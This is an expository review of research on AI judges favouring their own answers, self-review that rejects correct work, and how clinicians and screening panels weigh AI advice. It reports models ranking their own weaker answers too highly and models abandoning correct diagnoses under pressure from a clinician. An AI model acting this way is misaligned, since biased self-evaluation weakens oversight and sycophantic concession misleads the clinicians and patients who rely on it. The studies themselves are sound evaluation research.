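A model shows self-attribution bias when it rates the same work differently depending on where the work appears. It shows self-preference when it tends to choose its own answer over someone else's. Self-preference can occur even in a fresh conversation with the authors' names removed, because the answer still has the model's style and reflects its beliefs. It can also be justified, since a strong model should often prefer its own answers to those of a weak one.

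*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) reported that models could recognise their own summaries of news articles, and linked this ability to a preference for them. A comment on an online post about the paper offered an explanation that doesn't require favouritism. To mark an answer, a judge has to work out its own answer and compare the two, and two copies of the same model are more likely to agree than two different models. Such agreement is no better than favouritism at catching errors, because the judge makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote the answer.

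Later studies tried to separate bias from quality. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, compared the scores that judges gave their own answers with independent "gold" scores for the same answers. But a judge may also choose its own wrong answer simply because the question is too hard for it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this as follows:

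1. Take a question on which the judge's own answer is worse than a reference answer, and record the probability, p, that the judge picks its own.
2. Replace the judge's answer with another model's answer that is also worse than the reference, and record the probability, q, that the judge picks that one.
3. Count only the difference, p − q, as self-preference.

On a set of mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B picked its own wrong answers 54% of the time and other models' wrong answers 34% of the time, a bias of 20 percentage points towards its own. Llama 3.1 70B picked its own wrong answers 28% of the time and other models' slightly more often, so it had no bias in its own favour. When the researchers reran four earlier studies with this comparison as a control, only 10.4% of the apparent bias remained, though about half of the individual comparisons were still statistically significant. In the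 rerun of the 2024 experiment on news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 picked their own inferior summaries 18 to 23 percentage points less often than other models' inferior ones.

The control is imperfect, since one wrong answer can be more convincing than another. Most of the models are also old by now. A study of much newer ones found self-preference in every model it tested. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors in the United States. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told who had written them. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges placed the same answer. The average places in the table follow from the study's published figures:

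| Model | Place it gave its own answers | Place the other seven gave them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 |

Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, but the other judges also ranked it near the top, so the figure alone does not show extreme favouritism. GPT-5.6 Sol preferred its own answer in fewer comparisons (89.5%), but its ranking of that answer differed from the other judges' by three times as much as Claude's did. Both Qwen models favoured their own answers slightly while still ranking them near the bottom.

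Revealing the authors' names reduced the average bias by only about 0.09 places, so hiding names would offer little protection. Removing the scoring criteria also made little difference, leaving the bias at 1.26 places. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) studied judges that give a yes or no verdict on each of several specific criteria. Ansari and colleagues report that self-preference persisted in that setting too, even when the criteria were fully objective.

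If a model ranks its own answer higher than other judges rank that same answer, the difference cannot be explained by the model having written a better answer. But the comparison does not show whose ranking was correct. Doctors had not finished checking the answers, so a model might have favoured its own style or recognised a sound treatment that the other judges undervalued. The study also did not control for shared beliefs of the kind described in the forum comment.

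### Reviewers that are too harsh

A model reviewing its own work can also be too strict. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solve 100 olympiad mathematics problems. A reviewer then accepted or rejected each solution. After a rejection, the solver received the criticism and could revise its answer once.

| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Correct at the end |
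|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 52 |
| Same model | 41 of 48 | 18 of 52 | 58 |
| gpt-oss-20b, from another developer | 27 of 48 | 1 of 52 | 64 |

The second copy of the solver caught more errors than the outside reviewer, gpt-oss-20b, but wrongly rejected 35% of the right answers. The gain from 52 to 58 with the second copy as reviewer could be due to chance, whereas the gain with the outside reviewer was statistically significant. The comparison does not isolate the effect of authorship, since gpt-oss-20b may simply be better at math. Tanveer also counted unreadable reviews, which made up 16% of the outside reviewer's output, as acceptances. This lowered the rates at which the outside reviewer rejected right and wrong answers.

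The solver was also a judge in its own dispute, because it decided whether to act on each criticism. After a copy of itself reviewed its answers, it changed 32 of the 41 wrong ones and only 3 of the 18 right ones. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, an overseer who conceded at those rates would make about 927 correct rulings, compared with 900 from accepting every objection. That is better than the human judges did in the consultancy sessions, though it rests on few cases. Only 9 of the 32 changes to wrong answers produced the right answer, because these problems had many possible answers. Tanveer describes the solver's reluctance to revise as inertia that concealed the reviewer's mistakes, but inertia alone would not explain why the solver kept right answers more often than wrong ones.

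### Starting a fresh session

The simplest remedy for self-attribution bias is to copy the work into a new conversation and ask for a verdict there. Research by Tsui, cited in Song's *Cross-Context Review* (2026), gives good reason to expect this to help. The 14 models studied often left errors in their own output uncorrected but corrected the same errors when they came from outside, with an average "blind spot" of 64.5%.

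Song's experiment only partly supports the remedy. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 programs, technical documents and presentation scripts, and Song inserted five errors into each. The model then looked for the errors under different conditions. Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real, and reaches 100% only if both shares are 100%.

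| Review | Errors found | Reported errors that were real | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, work only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Original session, once | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, with the original instructions | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Original session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

The fresh session clearly beat a second review in the original session, but its lead over a single review in the original session could easily be due to chance. An earlier version of the paper reported a significant advantage over both. Song later found that the records of one run could not be verified and excluded that run, after which the advantage over a single review was no longer significant.

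The weak result may be due to the inserted errors, which the model had not made itself. In the patch experiment, self-attribution bias was strongest for work that a model really had produced, so Song's design may have missed much of the benefit of a fresh session. A fair test would use the model's own mistakes, as in the patch experiment, where the AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh conversation.

A fresh session does not remove self-preference, which appeared in the medical rankings even though none of the judges had a record of writing the answers. To address self-preference, Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of judges from different model families. A fresh session also does not protect a judge from a persuasive objection. Gemma gave way to 85% of opposing advice when it could not see its first answer, so an overseer that starts a fresh session and hears only the challenger may make fewer retention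 errors but more concession errors. It would be safer to have the fresh judge assess the work before it sees any objection, and to tell it how reliable the objector is.

Developers may still prefer to ask for a verdict in the original conversation, which is simpler to build and lets the model reuse earlier computation. Khullar and colleagues advise these developers not to rely mainly on tests in which the model judges work by people or other models, because its accuracy may drop only when it judges its own.

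## Trials of clinicians deciding whether to accept AI advice

A hospital can choose whether a doctor records her own diagnosis before she sees the AI's. If she does, she has to work through the case herself, which guards against automation bias. But she also becomes a party to the dispute she has to judge, because the AI may contradict the answer she wrote down. Researchers have tested this trade-off on practising clinicians, mostly in small studies that used written cases or stored images instead of patients.

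### Before or after the AI

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 70 American physicians to see a GPT-4 system's analysis either before or after writing their own. The system could also compare the two analyses, point out where they disagreed and discuss the case. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. Doctors then marked the answers without knowing which group each came from.

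Physicians who committed to an answer before seeing the AI's analysis scored 75% on average, and 82% after seeing it. Those who saw the analysis first averaged 85%. The difference between the two groups' final scores was not significant, but the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points. The AI alone scored 87%.

The order seemed to matter more for the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that would most directly affect a patient. On these parts, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). This result is less secure than it looks because it was one of several secondary comparisons, and because the researchers used a t-test on individual cases, which ignores that each physician completed several.

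The physicians who had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's analysis were still willing to change it. After they saw the analysis, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. All 14 physicians who never asked the AI a question also changed some part of their answers.

Radiologists were far more reluctant to accept AI advice in an earlier experiment, reported in *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022). Nineteen veterinary radiologists examined X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings, such as signs of a particular disease. Eleven saw the AI's findings alongside each image, and the other eight saw them only after recording their own. Those eight revised only about 5% of the judgements that the AI contradicted.

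The table shows how accurate the two groups were on findings about which radiologists rarely disagree, where the right answer is clearest:

| When the radiologist saw the AI's findings | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Together with the image | 96% | 62% |
| After committing | 94% | 66% |

Committing first lowered accuracy by two points when the AI was right and raised it by four when the AI was wrong. At those rates, it would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong on more than a third of findings, but the AI was wrong on 6% of all the findings in the study. These differences are uncertain because the study had so few radiologists, but they show why a safeguard against automation bias can do more harm than good when the AI is usually right.

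The radiologists who committed first were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. When they reported a finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a second opinion 6% of the time, compared with 11% in the other group. For critical findings, the figures were 9% and 22%. Some participants never asked for a second opinion, so a few individuals may account for much of the gap. If the effect is real, committing first makes people less likely to consult someone who has not taken a side.

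Besides stubbornness, the radiologists may have changed so little because they had to reopen each finished case and check a long list of findings, most of which were absent. Everett's system set out the disagreements and required physicians to revise or keep their answers, which may be why they revised more. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises a meta-analysis of 52 studies in which clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either the clinician or the AI handed the case to the other. These workflows differ in more than who commits to an answer first, so the comparison only loosely supports showing the AI's answer early.

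### Professors and residents

More experienced clinicians have better reason to trust their own diagnoses, but they may also trust them too much. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) compared three professors of ear medicine with ten residents (doctors still training in the specialty). Each doctor classified 100 eardrum images as chronic infection, fluid behind the eardrum or neither. Three months later, they classified the same images in a new order with the AI's answer in view. The AI was right on 95 of the images.

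The clinicians' first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of the 1,300 readings. They accepted the AI's answer in 79.2% of these disagreements. Their final diagnosis was right in 95.9% of the cases where they accepted it and in 31.7% of those where they rejected it.

Those percentages do not directly give the rates of retention and concession errors, because with three possible answers the clinician and the AI can both be wrong. The other published counts narrow the possibilities enough to calculate a range for each:

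| | Professors | Residents |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis right, all images | 78.7% | 59.7% |
| Disagreements in which the AI was right | 61–62 | 381–387 |
| Retention errors among these | 13–14 (21–23%) | 50–56 (13–14%) |
| Disagreements in which the clinician was right | 12–13 | 28–34 |
| Concession errors among these | 1–2 (8–15%) | 11–12 (33–41%) |

Professors made retention errors more often than residents and concession errors less often, although they had only 12 or 13 right answers to defend. They were justified in being somewhat firmer, because by the odds formula given earlier, a professor should expect to be right in about 16% of disagreements with this AI and a resident in about 7%. The counts in the table agree closely with these figures. But even the professors were usually wrong when they disagreed with the AI. With its help they reached 89.7% accuracy, compared with 93.8%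 for the senior residents.

Junior residents deferred to the AI more than the professors did, but were worse at choosing when to reject its answer. In disagreements where the AI was right, they made retention errors (wrongly keeping their own answer) 16–18% of the time, compared with 6–10% for senior residents. When they rejected the AI's answer, their final diagnosis was right only 16.7% of the time.

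Together, the 13 clinicians accepted about 85% of the AI's correct challenges and 30% of its mistaken ones. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, an overseer with these rates would make about 929 correct rulings, compared with 900 from accepting everything. In the study itself, however, the AI was right in about nine out of ten disagreements. Always accepting its answer would have given the right diagnosis in 443 to 448 of the 499 disagreements, whereas the clinicians were right in 412.

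The study is an imperfect test of commitment, because the clinicians had made their first diagnoses three months earlier and none had to reverse one in front of a patient or colleague. Some of the changes were probably inconsistency, since the clinicians also abandoned 33 correct diagnoses that the AI had agreed with. The AI agreed with 13 or 14 of the 15 correct diagnoses that professors abandoned, which gives little support to Yi and colleagues' suggestion that it may have misled them.

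### When the AI is the weaker side

Deferring is riskier when the AI is less accurate than the clinician. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues tested this with 228 American critical care physicians in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026). The physicians had to decide how much fluid to give patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and whether to use drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers chose complex cases, in which the AI's advice tended to be poor. The physicians saw the advice together with the case and did not record an answer first.

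Five specialists had rated every possible treatment in advance. Always following the AI's single recommendation would have produced the best available treatment in 31.8% of decisions. Physicians who saw that recommendation chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.1% for physicians without advice. That difference could be due to chance, but the physicians who saw the recommendation clearly did much better than they would have by always following it.

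Physicians showed some automation bias. Those who received AI advice chose the recommended plan 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for those without advice. The increase was about as large for poor recommendations as for good ones. But when the advice was poor, physicians often chose a plan close to the recommended one, for example by accepting the amount of fluid and changing the drugs. These similar plans were far more likely to be the best treatment than plans that differed more from the advice.

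A trial that counts only acceptances and rejections would miss such partial concessions. This trial cannot measure retention or concession errors because the physicians did not record an answer before seeing the advice. It does show that clinicians can resist poor advice without that step. One participant said the AI prompted more thought because it felt as if "someone else was watching over me judging my decision".

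Less directive advice did not help. Physicians who saw two or three options to consider chose the best treatment 47.9% of the time, compared with 42.9% for those who saw options to avoid. Some physicians disliked comparing conflicting suggestions, which may have left them less attention for the patient.

Good advice may not help if clinicians give it too little weight, as people often do with advice from others. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, in which AI assistance did not improve average accuracy, although the AI alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists. The assistance helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, and it did harm when the AI was uncertain.

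### When both make the same mistake

An overseer who commits first can compare two opinions, but she has nothing to rule on if both contain the same error. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, the experts estimated again with the help of an AI. Among final estimates that were wrong, the researchers calculated how much weight the experts seemed to give each source:

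| AI's estimate | Weight on the expert's first estimate | Weight on the AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the expert's and wrong in the same direction | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| More than 15 percentage points from the expert's | 0.47 | 0.43 |

The researchers interpret this as confirmation bias, since the experts relied more on the AI when it repeated their own mistake. The evidence is weak because the researchers selected cases partly based on the final estimate. It is also hard to tell statistically which estimate the expert followed when the two are close.

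*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the same experiment, found that wrong AI advice overturned a correct first estimate about 7% of the time. Experts who had more experience, or who had been more confident in their first estimates, relied less on the AI. Time pressure made the experts rely on it more.

Other professionals also seem to prefer AI advice that agrees with them. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), as summarised by Rosbach and colleagues, found that psychologists favoured AI suggestions that matched their own judgement. Those who considered themselves more expert were more sceptical of suggestions that conflicted with it. Rosbach and colleagues also describe a study by Rosenbacke in which physicians assessed the risk of recurring ear infections. When the AI confirmed a wrong decision, almost none of them changed it, and such cases made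 up two-thirds of the study's errors.

A clinician's confidence in her first diagnosis may also affect how she reads later evidence. In *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues (2022) gave family doctors in England a brief description of a patient and asked them to make a diagnosis and rate their certainty. In the second experiment, the 248 doctors could then request up to seven more facts, which the researchers had written to be neutral.

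For each extra point of certainty, doctors rated these neutral facts about half a point more supportive of their diagnosis (both on ten-point scales). They also requested fewer facts, and their odds of changing the diagnosis were 32% lower. The researchers did not assign certainty at random, so some confident doctors may have had better grounds for their diagnosis. But one would expect this pattern if doctors misread evidence as Rabin and Schrag's model describes.

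Showing the doctors a list of 12 possible diagnoses did not make them more open to changing their minds. When they had seen the list, they rated the neutral facts as slightly more supportive of their first diagnosis. Kourtidis and colleagues suspect that doctors found their own diagnosis on the list and felt reassured.

### An AI that has read the clinician's diagnosis

An AI's list may contain the clinician's diagnoses because the clinician supplied them. In Everett's trial, physicians who answered before seeing the AI's advice pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The system had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering those answers. In a sample of 29 such cases, its supposedly independent list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time. When the AI had not seen a physician's answers, its list contained all three of the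 physician's diagnoses from a matched case 3% of the time. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

Everett and colleagues made this comparison only after noticing the problem in the transcripts, and the sample was small. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, later tested the newer GPT-4o on material from the trial. Giving GPT-4o the clinician's list of diagnoses raised the share of its own lists that had at least three diagnoses in common with the clinician's from 8.3% to 79.4%.

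The trial's main comparison therefore cannot show whether physicians who committed first scored lower on the final diagnosis and next steps because they resisted the AI or because they received less independent advice. If the AI repeats a physician's own ideas, she may also mistake them for a second opinion and become more confident without good reason.

Lopez and colleagues then tested eight models in 21 configurations on 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model first analysed the case alone, then received a clinician's list of diagnoses that either included or omitted the correct one. Lists that omitted the correct diagnosis made the models, on average, 5.4 percentage points less likely to include it in their own lists. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, while Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed. Lists that included the correct diagnosis raised the rate by 20.4 points,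 although some of that gain probably came from copying.

The misleading lists also contained harmful next steps that an inexperienced clinician might suggest. Over 20 runs of each case, GPT-4o repeated at least once 77.8% of the steps that experts thought could lead to death, and GPT-5 on its highest reasoning setting repeated 25.9%. Keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half the runs reduced the average across all models from 32.1% to 5.3%, but removed about a fifth of the helpful steps that models had adopted from good clinicians.

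In another test, a simulated clinician argued with the model about its leading diagnosis. If the model was wrong, the clinician argued for the correct diagnosis, and if it was right, for a plausible alternative. The results show how often each model made the two kinds of error when it was the party being challenged:

| Model | Kept a wrong diagnosis | Gave up a right diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 99.6% |
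| GPT-4o | 0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5, without reasoning | 13.6% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5, with extended reasoning | 73.7% | 6.2% |
| Qwen3 80B, reasoning version | 88.1% | 6.6% |

GPT-4o accepts correct and mistaken arguments at nearly the same rate, so a clinician who persuades it learns almost nothing about whether she is right. GPT-5 with extended reasoning accepts correct arguments about four times as often as mistaken ones, so its agreement is better evidence, but it still rejects most correct arguments. A hospital might prefer such a model for second opinions, but clinicians would often fail to correct its mistakes.

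Telling the model that the clinician was unsure of her reasoning reduced the harm from misleading lists. Such lists had lowered the share of cases in which GPT-5 without reasoning included the correct diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%. The warning eliminated this drop without removing the benefit of good lists. For models that defer easily to the clinician, Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the AI's analysis before entering the clinician's.

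Software could run the AI on the patient's record, hide that analysis until the clinician has recorded her own diagnosis, and then show her both. She would still be a party to any disagreement, but neither her first answer nor the AI's would have influenced the other. For this to work, the record given to the AI must include what she observed, such as the stiff neck in the earlier example, but not the conclusion she drew from it. A tool like Penda's reviews the diagnosis a clinician has just entered, so it would first have to analyse the case with that field hidden.

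## Breast screening records of radiologists ruling on AI findings

Most of the clinician trials took place outside real patient care. Breast screening comes closer to ordinary practice, because many programmes already have two people examine each mammogram (a breast X-ray) and a panel settle their disagreements. When an AI does some of the examining, the panel has to rule on its findings as well. Biopsies and later diagnoses show, at least in part, which judgements were right.

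### How screening programmes settle disagreements

In double reading, two readers assess each mammogram separately, and either can flag it as suspicious. Radiologists then decide by consensus discussion, or arbitration, whether to recall the woman for further tests. If they dismiss the flag, she receives a normal result. The positive predictive value of recall is the share of recalled women who turn out to have cancer.

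An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result but before the next screening is due. Not all of these result from mistakes. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) cites reviews in which radiologists who knew the diagnosis could see 20–25% of interval cancers on the earlier mammogram.

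Panels dismiss some cancers even when no AI is involved. Martiniussen and colleagues studied 487,118 women in Norway, where panels dismissed readers' flags on 30,242 mammograms. Of these women, 117 had an interval cancer within two years and 277 had a cancer found at their next screening, together about 1.3%. Their odds of an interval cancer were 2.4 times those of women whom neither reader had flagged, and they accounted for 12.8% of all interval cancers. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* reports a similar figure for a Swiss programme, where panels had discussed 26.1% of the later interval cancers and sent only 13.5% for further tests, dismissing the other 12.6%.

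Whether panel members are parties to the dispute depends on local rules. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the panel in Germany, which includes at least the two original readers and a head radiologist. Each original reader therefore helps rule on her own reading.

### How panels in Stockholm treated the AI's flags

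*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) describes ScreenTrustCAD, a trial that ran at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm from April 2021 to June 2022. Two radiologists and an AI made by Lunit each read every mammogram without seeing the others' findings. If any of them flagged a mammogram, two radiologists held a consensus discussion, in which they could see the AI's score and its outline of any suspicious area.

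The two discussants were "not necessarily the same" as the two original readers, because the hospital used whoever was available. If it had picked the discussants at random from its 11 breast radiologists, about 35% of panels would have included at least one original reader. The published recall rates therefore combine panels that judged a member's own reading with panels that did not.

*Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, which Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues published in the journal *Radiology* in 2025, sorts the results for 54,991 women by who had flagged the mammogram:

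| Flagged by | Mammograms | Recalled | Cancers found | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22% |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4% |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25.0% |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5% |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34.2% |

Panels were three times as likely to recall a woman flagged only by one radiologist as a woman flagged only by the AI. Yet they found cancer in 22% of the women they recalled after only the AI flagged them, compared with 3.4% of those they recalled after only one radiologist did. The pattern was similar when two of the three readers had flagged the woman.

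These figures don't measure how many cancers the panels missed. The panels recalled 86 of the 1,886 women with AI-only flags and dismissed the other 1,800, who had no biopsy. If none of those 1,800 women had cancer, the panels ruled almost perfectly, but if 1% did, the panels missed 18 cancers, nearly as many as the 19 they found. At the rate Martiniussen and colleagues found for dismissed flags in Norway, about 23 of the 1,800 would have had a cancer diagnosed by their next screening, though not all of those cancers would have been visible when the panels ruled.

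A high positive predictive value can simply mean that a panel is strict about recalls. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) reports on Hungarian clinics where an AI checked mammograms that double reading had already cleared, and a further radiologist ruled on its flags. In a first pilot, this arbiter recalled six women, 1.5% of those flagged, and all six had cancer. In a larger pilot, which included the first one's cases, arbiters recalled 22 women (2.1%), of whom 13 had cancer. In routine use they recalled 48 (4.0%), of whom 11 had cancer. The positive predictive value fell from 100% to 23% as recall became more common. The clinics also changed the AI's threshold before routine use, so the arbiters' strictness was not the only difference.

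One comparison in the Stockholm table holds despite the missing biopsies. When the AI and one radiologist flagged a mammogram, at least 61 of 632 women had cancer. When both radiologists flagged it and the AI did not, the panels found 9 cancers among 629 women. The second group would match the first only if 52 (19%) of the 269 women the panels dismissed from it also had cancer. That is hard to believe, since only 2.5% of the women recalled from that group had it. The panels therefore recalled a larger share of women from the group where cancer was less likely.

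The clearest mistake in these data is that panels deferred too much to colleagues. They recalled 623 women whom only radiologists had flagged, and found 18 cancers. Whether they also gave the AI too little weight depends on what happened to the women they did not recall. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, a news report on the analysis, says that Dembrower and colleagues planned to look for interval cancers among these women after a longer follow-up. It also quotes their caution that recall may have been low because the signs were "less obvious for a radiologist", rather than because radiologists mistrusted the AI.

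Longer follow-up will not show whether adding the AI reduces interval cancers overall. *AI for mammography screening* (2023), a comment on the trial, points out that the AI read every woman's mammogram, so there is no comparison group without it.

### An NHS study with three years of follow-up

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, could check what became of the women whose flags the arbiters dismissed. They used old mammograms from two London screening centres, most of them taken in 2016, and counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months. After exclusions they had 45,602 women, of whom 723 had cancer. They compared two arrangements:

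1. In the human arm, the two original readers' decisions stood as the first and second readings.
2. In the AI arm, a Google AI replaced the second reader.

In both arms, one centre sent only disagreements to arbitration, and the other sent every case that either reader had flagged. Pairs drawn from 22 experienced readers arbitrated these cases afresh. They first looked at the current mammogram and any mammogram from the previous screening, then saw the human readers' notes and, in the AI arm, the areas the AI had marked.

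The table shows the share of cancers that at least one reader flagged before arbitration, and the share still marked for recall after the arbiters ruled. The last row shows specificity, the share of cancer-free women correctly cleared.

| | Two human readers: before → after | One reader and AI: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at that screening (352) | 100% → 92.6% | 99.1% → 92.3% |
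| Interval cancers (136) | 15.4% → 5.9% | 32.4% → 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next screening (235) | 12.8% → 5.5% | 34.0% → 8.1% |
| Specificity | 91.3% → 96.5% | 88.2% → 96.8% |

The final results of the two arms were close. The AI arm needed 46% fewer initial readings but more arbitrations, and Warren and colleagues estimate that it would cut total reading time by 36% at one centre and 44% at the other. Before arbitration, the AI arm had flagged more than twice as many of the cancers that were found later as the other arm had, but arbitration removed most of that advantage.

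The arbiters overruled the AI on 93 women who did have cancer: 13 whose cancer the original screening had found, 28 with interval cancers and 52 with cancers found at the next screening. The published percentages also allow an estimate of how many flags of each kind the AI raised:

| Women flagged by the AI | Number | Overruled by the arbiters |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer found at that screening | about 332 | 13 (4%) |
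| Cancer found later | about 105 | 80 (76%) |
| No cancer | 3,124 | 2,307 (74%) |

The arbiters accepted nearly all the AI's flags on cancers that the original radiologists had also found, partly because one centre did not arbitrate when the AI and the first reader agreed. But the arbiters overruled the AI at about the same rate on cancers found later as on false alarms. In these two groups, arbitration reduced recalls but did not distinguish women with cancer from women without it.

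The arbiters overruled 2,400 AI flags, of which 93 (3.9%) concerned women with cancer. To catch all 93, they would have had to recall 2,307 women without cancer, or about 25 for each cancer. Whether that would be worthwhile depends on how much the 93 women would have gained from earlier treatment, which the study did not measure.

### Why the arbiters overruled correct flags

Some of the AI's flags were correct only by accident. Warren and colleagues knew the cancer's position in 84 of the 93 women, and in 36 of those 84 the AI had marked only the wrong places. An arbiter who dismissed such a mark was right about the mark, although the woman did have cancer. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, a study of 46 interval cancers on three-dimensional mammograms, found a similar pattern. An AI marked the right place in 16 of them and the wrong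 place in 11.

False marks may also have distracted arbiters from correct ones. In 20 of the 84 women, the AI had marked both the cancer and at least one harmless area. The 93 overruled cases averaged 1.27 false marks, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer. Neither problem explains the 24 women in whom the AI marked only the cancer.

Unlike the AI, the arbiters could also compare the mammogram with one from the previous screening, and a suspicious area that has not changed in three years may seem less worrying. Earlier images were available for 75.3% of the 93 overruled cases, compared with 50.5% of all arbitrations in the AI arm. Arbiters said that these images, when available, had affected their decision in 65.7% of the overruled cases and 60.0% of all cases. Earlier images therefore played a part in about half of the 93 mistakes. Using them was reasonable, as it was for the clinician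 in the earlier example to rely on the stiff neck that the AI had not seen, but here the images often misled the arbiters.

The arbiters had good reason to be sceptical because the AI raised many false alarms. Excluding cancers that the original screening found, only about 3% of the women flagged by the AI had cancer. An arbiter who sees nothing convincing in such a case should usually dismiss it. Across both arms, 8,148 of the 8,732 arbitrations involved women without cancer.

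Results from the human arm suggest that the arbiters' main difficulty was seeing these cancers at all. Every flag in that arm came from a colleague, yet the arbiters dismissed 30 of the 51 later cancers that a reader had flagged (59%) and about 60% of the false alarms, so they could not tell the two apart. In the AI arm, they were stricter with both by a similar amount, dismissing 75% of the later cancers and 73% of the false alarms.

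That extra strictness could come from distrust of the AI or from fainter signs in the mammograms it flagged. If distrust were the cause, the AI's dismissed flags should include a higher share of cancers than dismissed flags from people. The share was 3.9% for the AI and about 2.3% in the human arm, but the AI's figure falls to about 2% when counting only women in whom it had marked a cancer's true position. The human readers may also have marked the wrong places, so a fair comparison might still show some distrust.

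The arbiters' comments are ambiguous. They were dissatisfied with the AI's assessment in 87% of the 93 overruled cases and 48% of all cases in the AI arm, but people naturally report dissatisfaction with advice they have just rejected. Of the 21 who completed a survey afterwards, 15 said they "somewhat trusted" the AI, and only one did not trust it at all. Twelve thought it unreliable because it flagged too many calcifications (small calcium deposits). Only one of the 22 arbiters had used such a tool before, so their trust may change with experience.

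Loyalty to colleagues better explains the Stockholm results. When only the AI flagged a mammogram there, the panel knew that two colleagues had found nothing wrong with it. Dembrower et al. suggest that this made the panel more likely to dismiss the flag. Some deference was justified, because two independent normal readings are evidence. But panels gave far less weight to the AI's normal readings, even though cancer was rare when both radiologists flagged a mammogram and the AI did not. In the NHS study, the arbiters in the AI arm saw only one colleague's opinion, so they had fewer colleagues to be loyal to.

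### Party bias and distrust of the AI

A panel member who did the original reading may dismiss an AI's flag to defend that reading, but any radiologist may dismiss one out of distrust of AI. The NHS arbiters were pairs formed for the study, who ruled on anonymous mammograms that were mostly several years old. Warren and colleagues do not say whether any arbiter had originally read the same case, but few would have remembered it. The pairs overruled about three-quarters of both the AI's false alarms and its early warnings of cancer. The separate arbiters in Hungary dismissed at least 96% of the AI's flags. Radiologists can therefore overrule an AI very often without being parties to the dispute.

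Being a party may still make a difference. In Stockholm, the AI had a disadvantage that a radiologist did not. When only the AI flagged a mammogram, both original readers had called it normal, so either of them would have come to the panel already disagreeing with the flag. When only one radiologist flagged a mammogram, an original reader on the panel was as likely to have raised the flag as not.

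A rough calculation suggests that this disadvantage explains only part of the gap. If 35% of panels included an original reader and those panels dismissed every AI-only flag, the other panels would need a recall rate of about 7% to produce the overall rate of 4.6%, which is still only half the rate for flags from a single radiologist. Distrust, fainter signs or radiologists on the panel arguing for their own flags could explain the rest of the gap.

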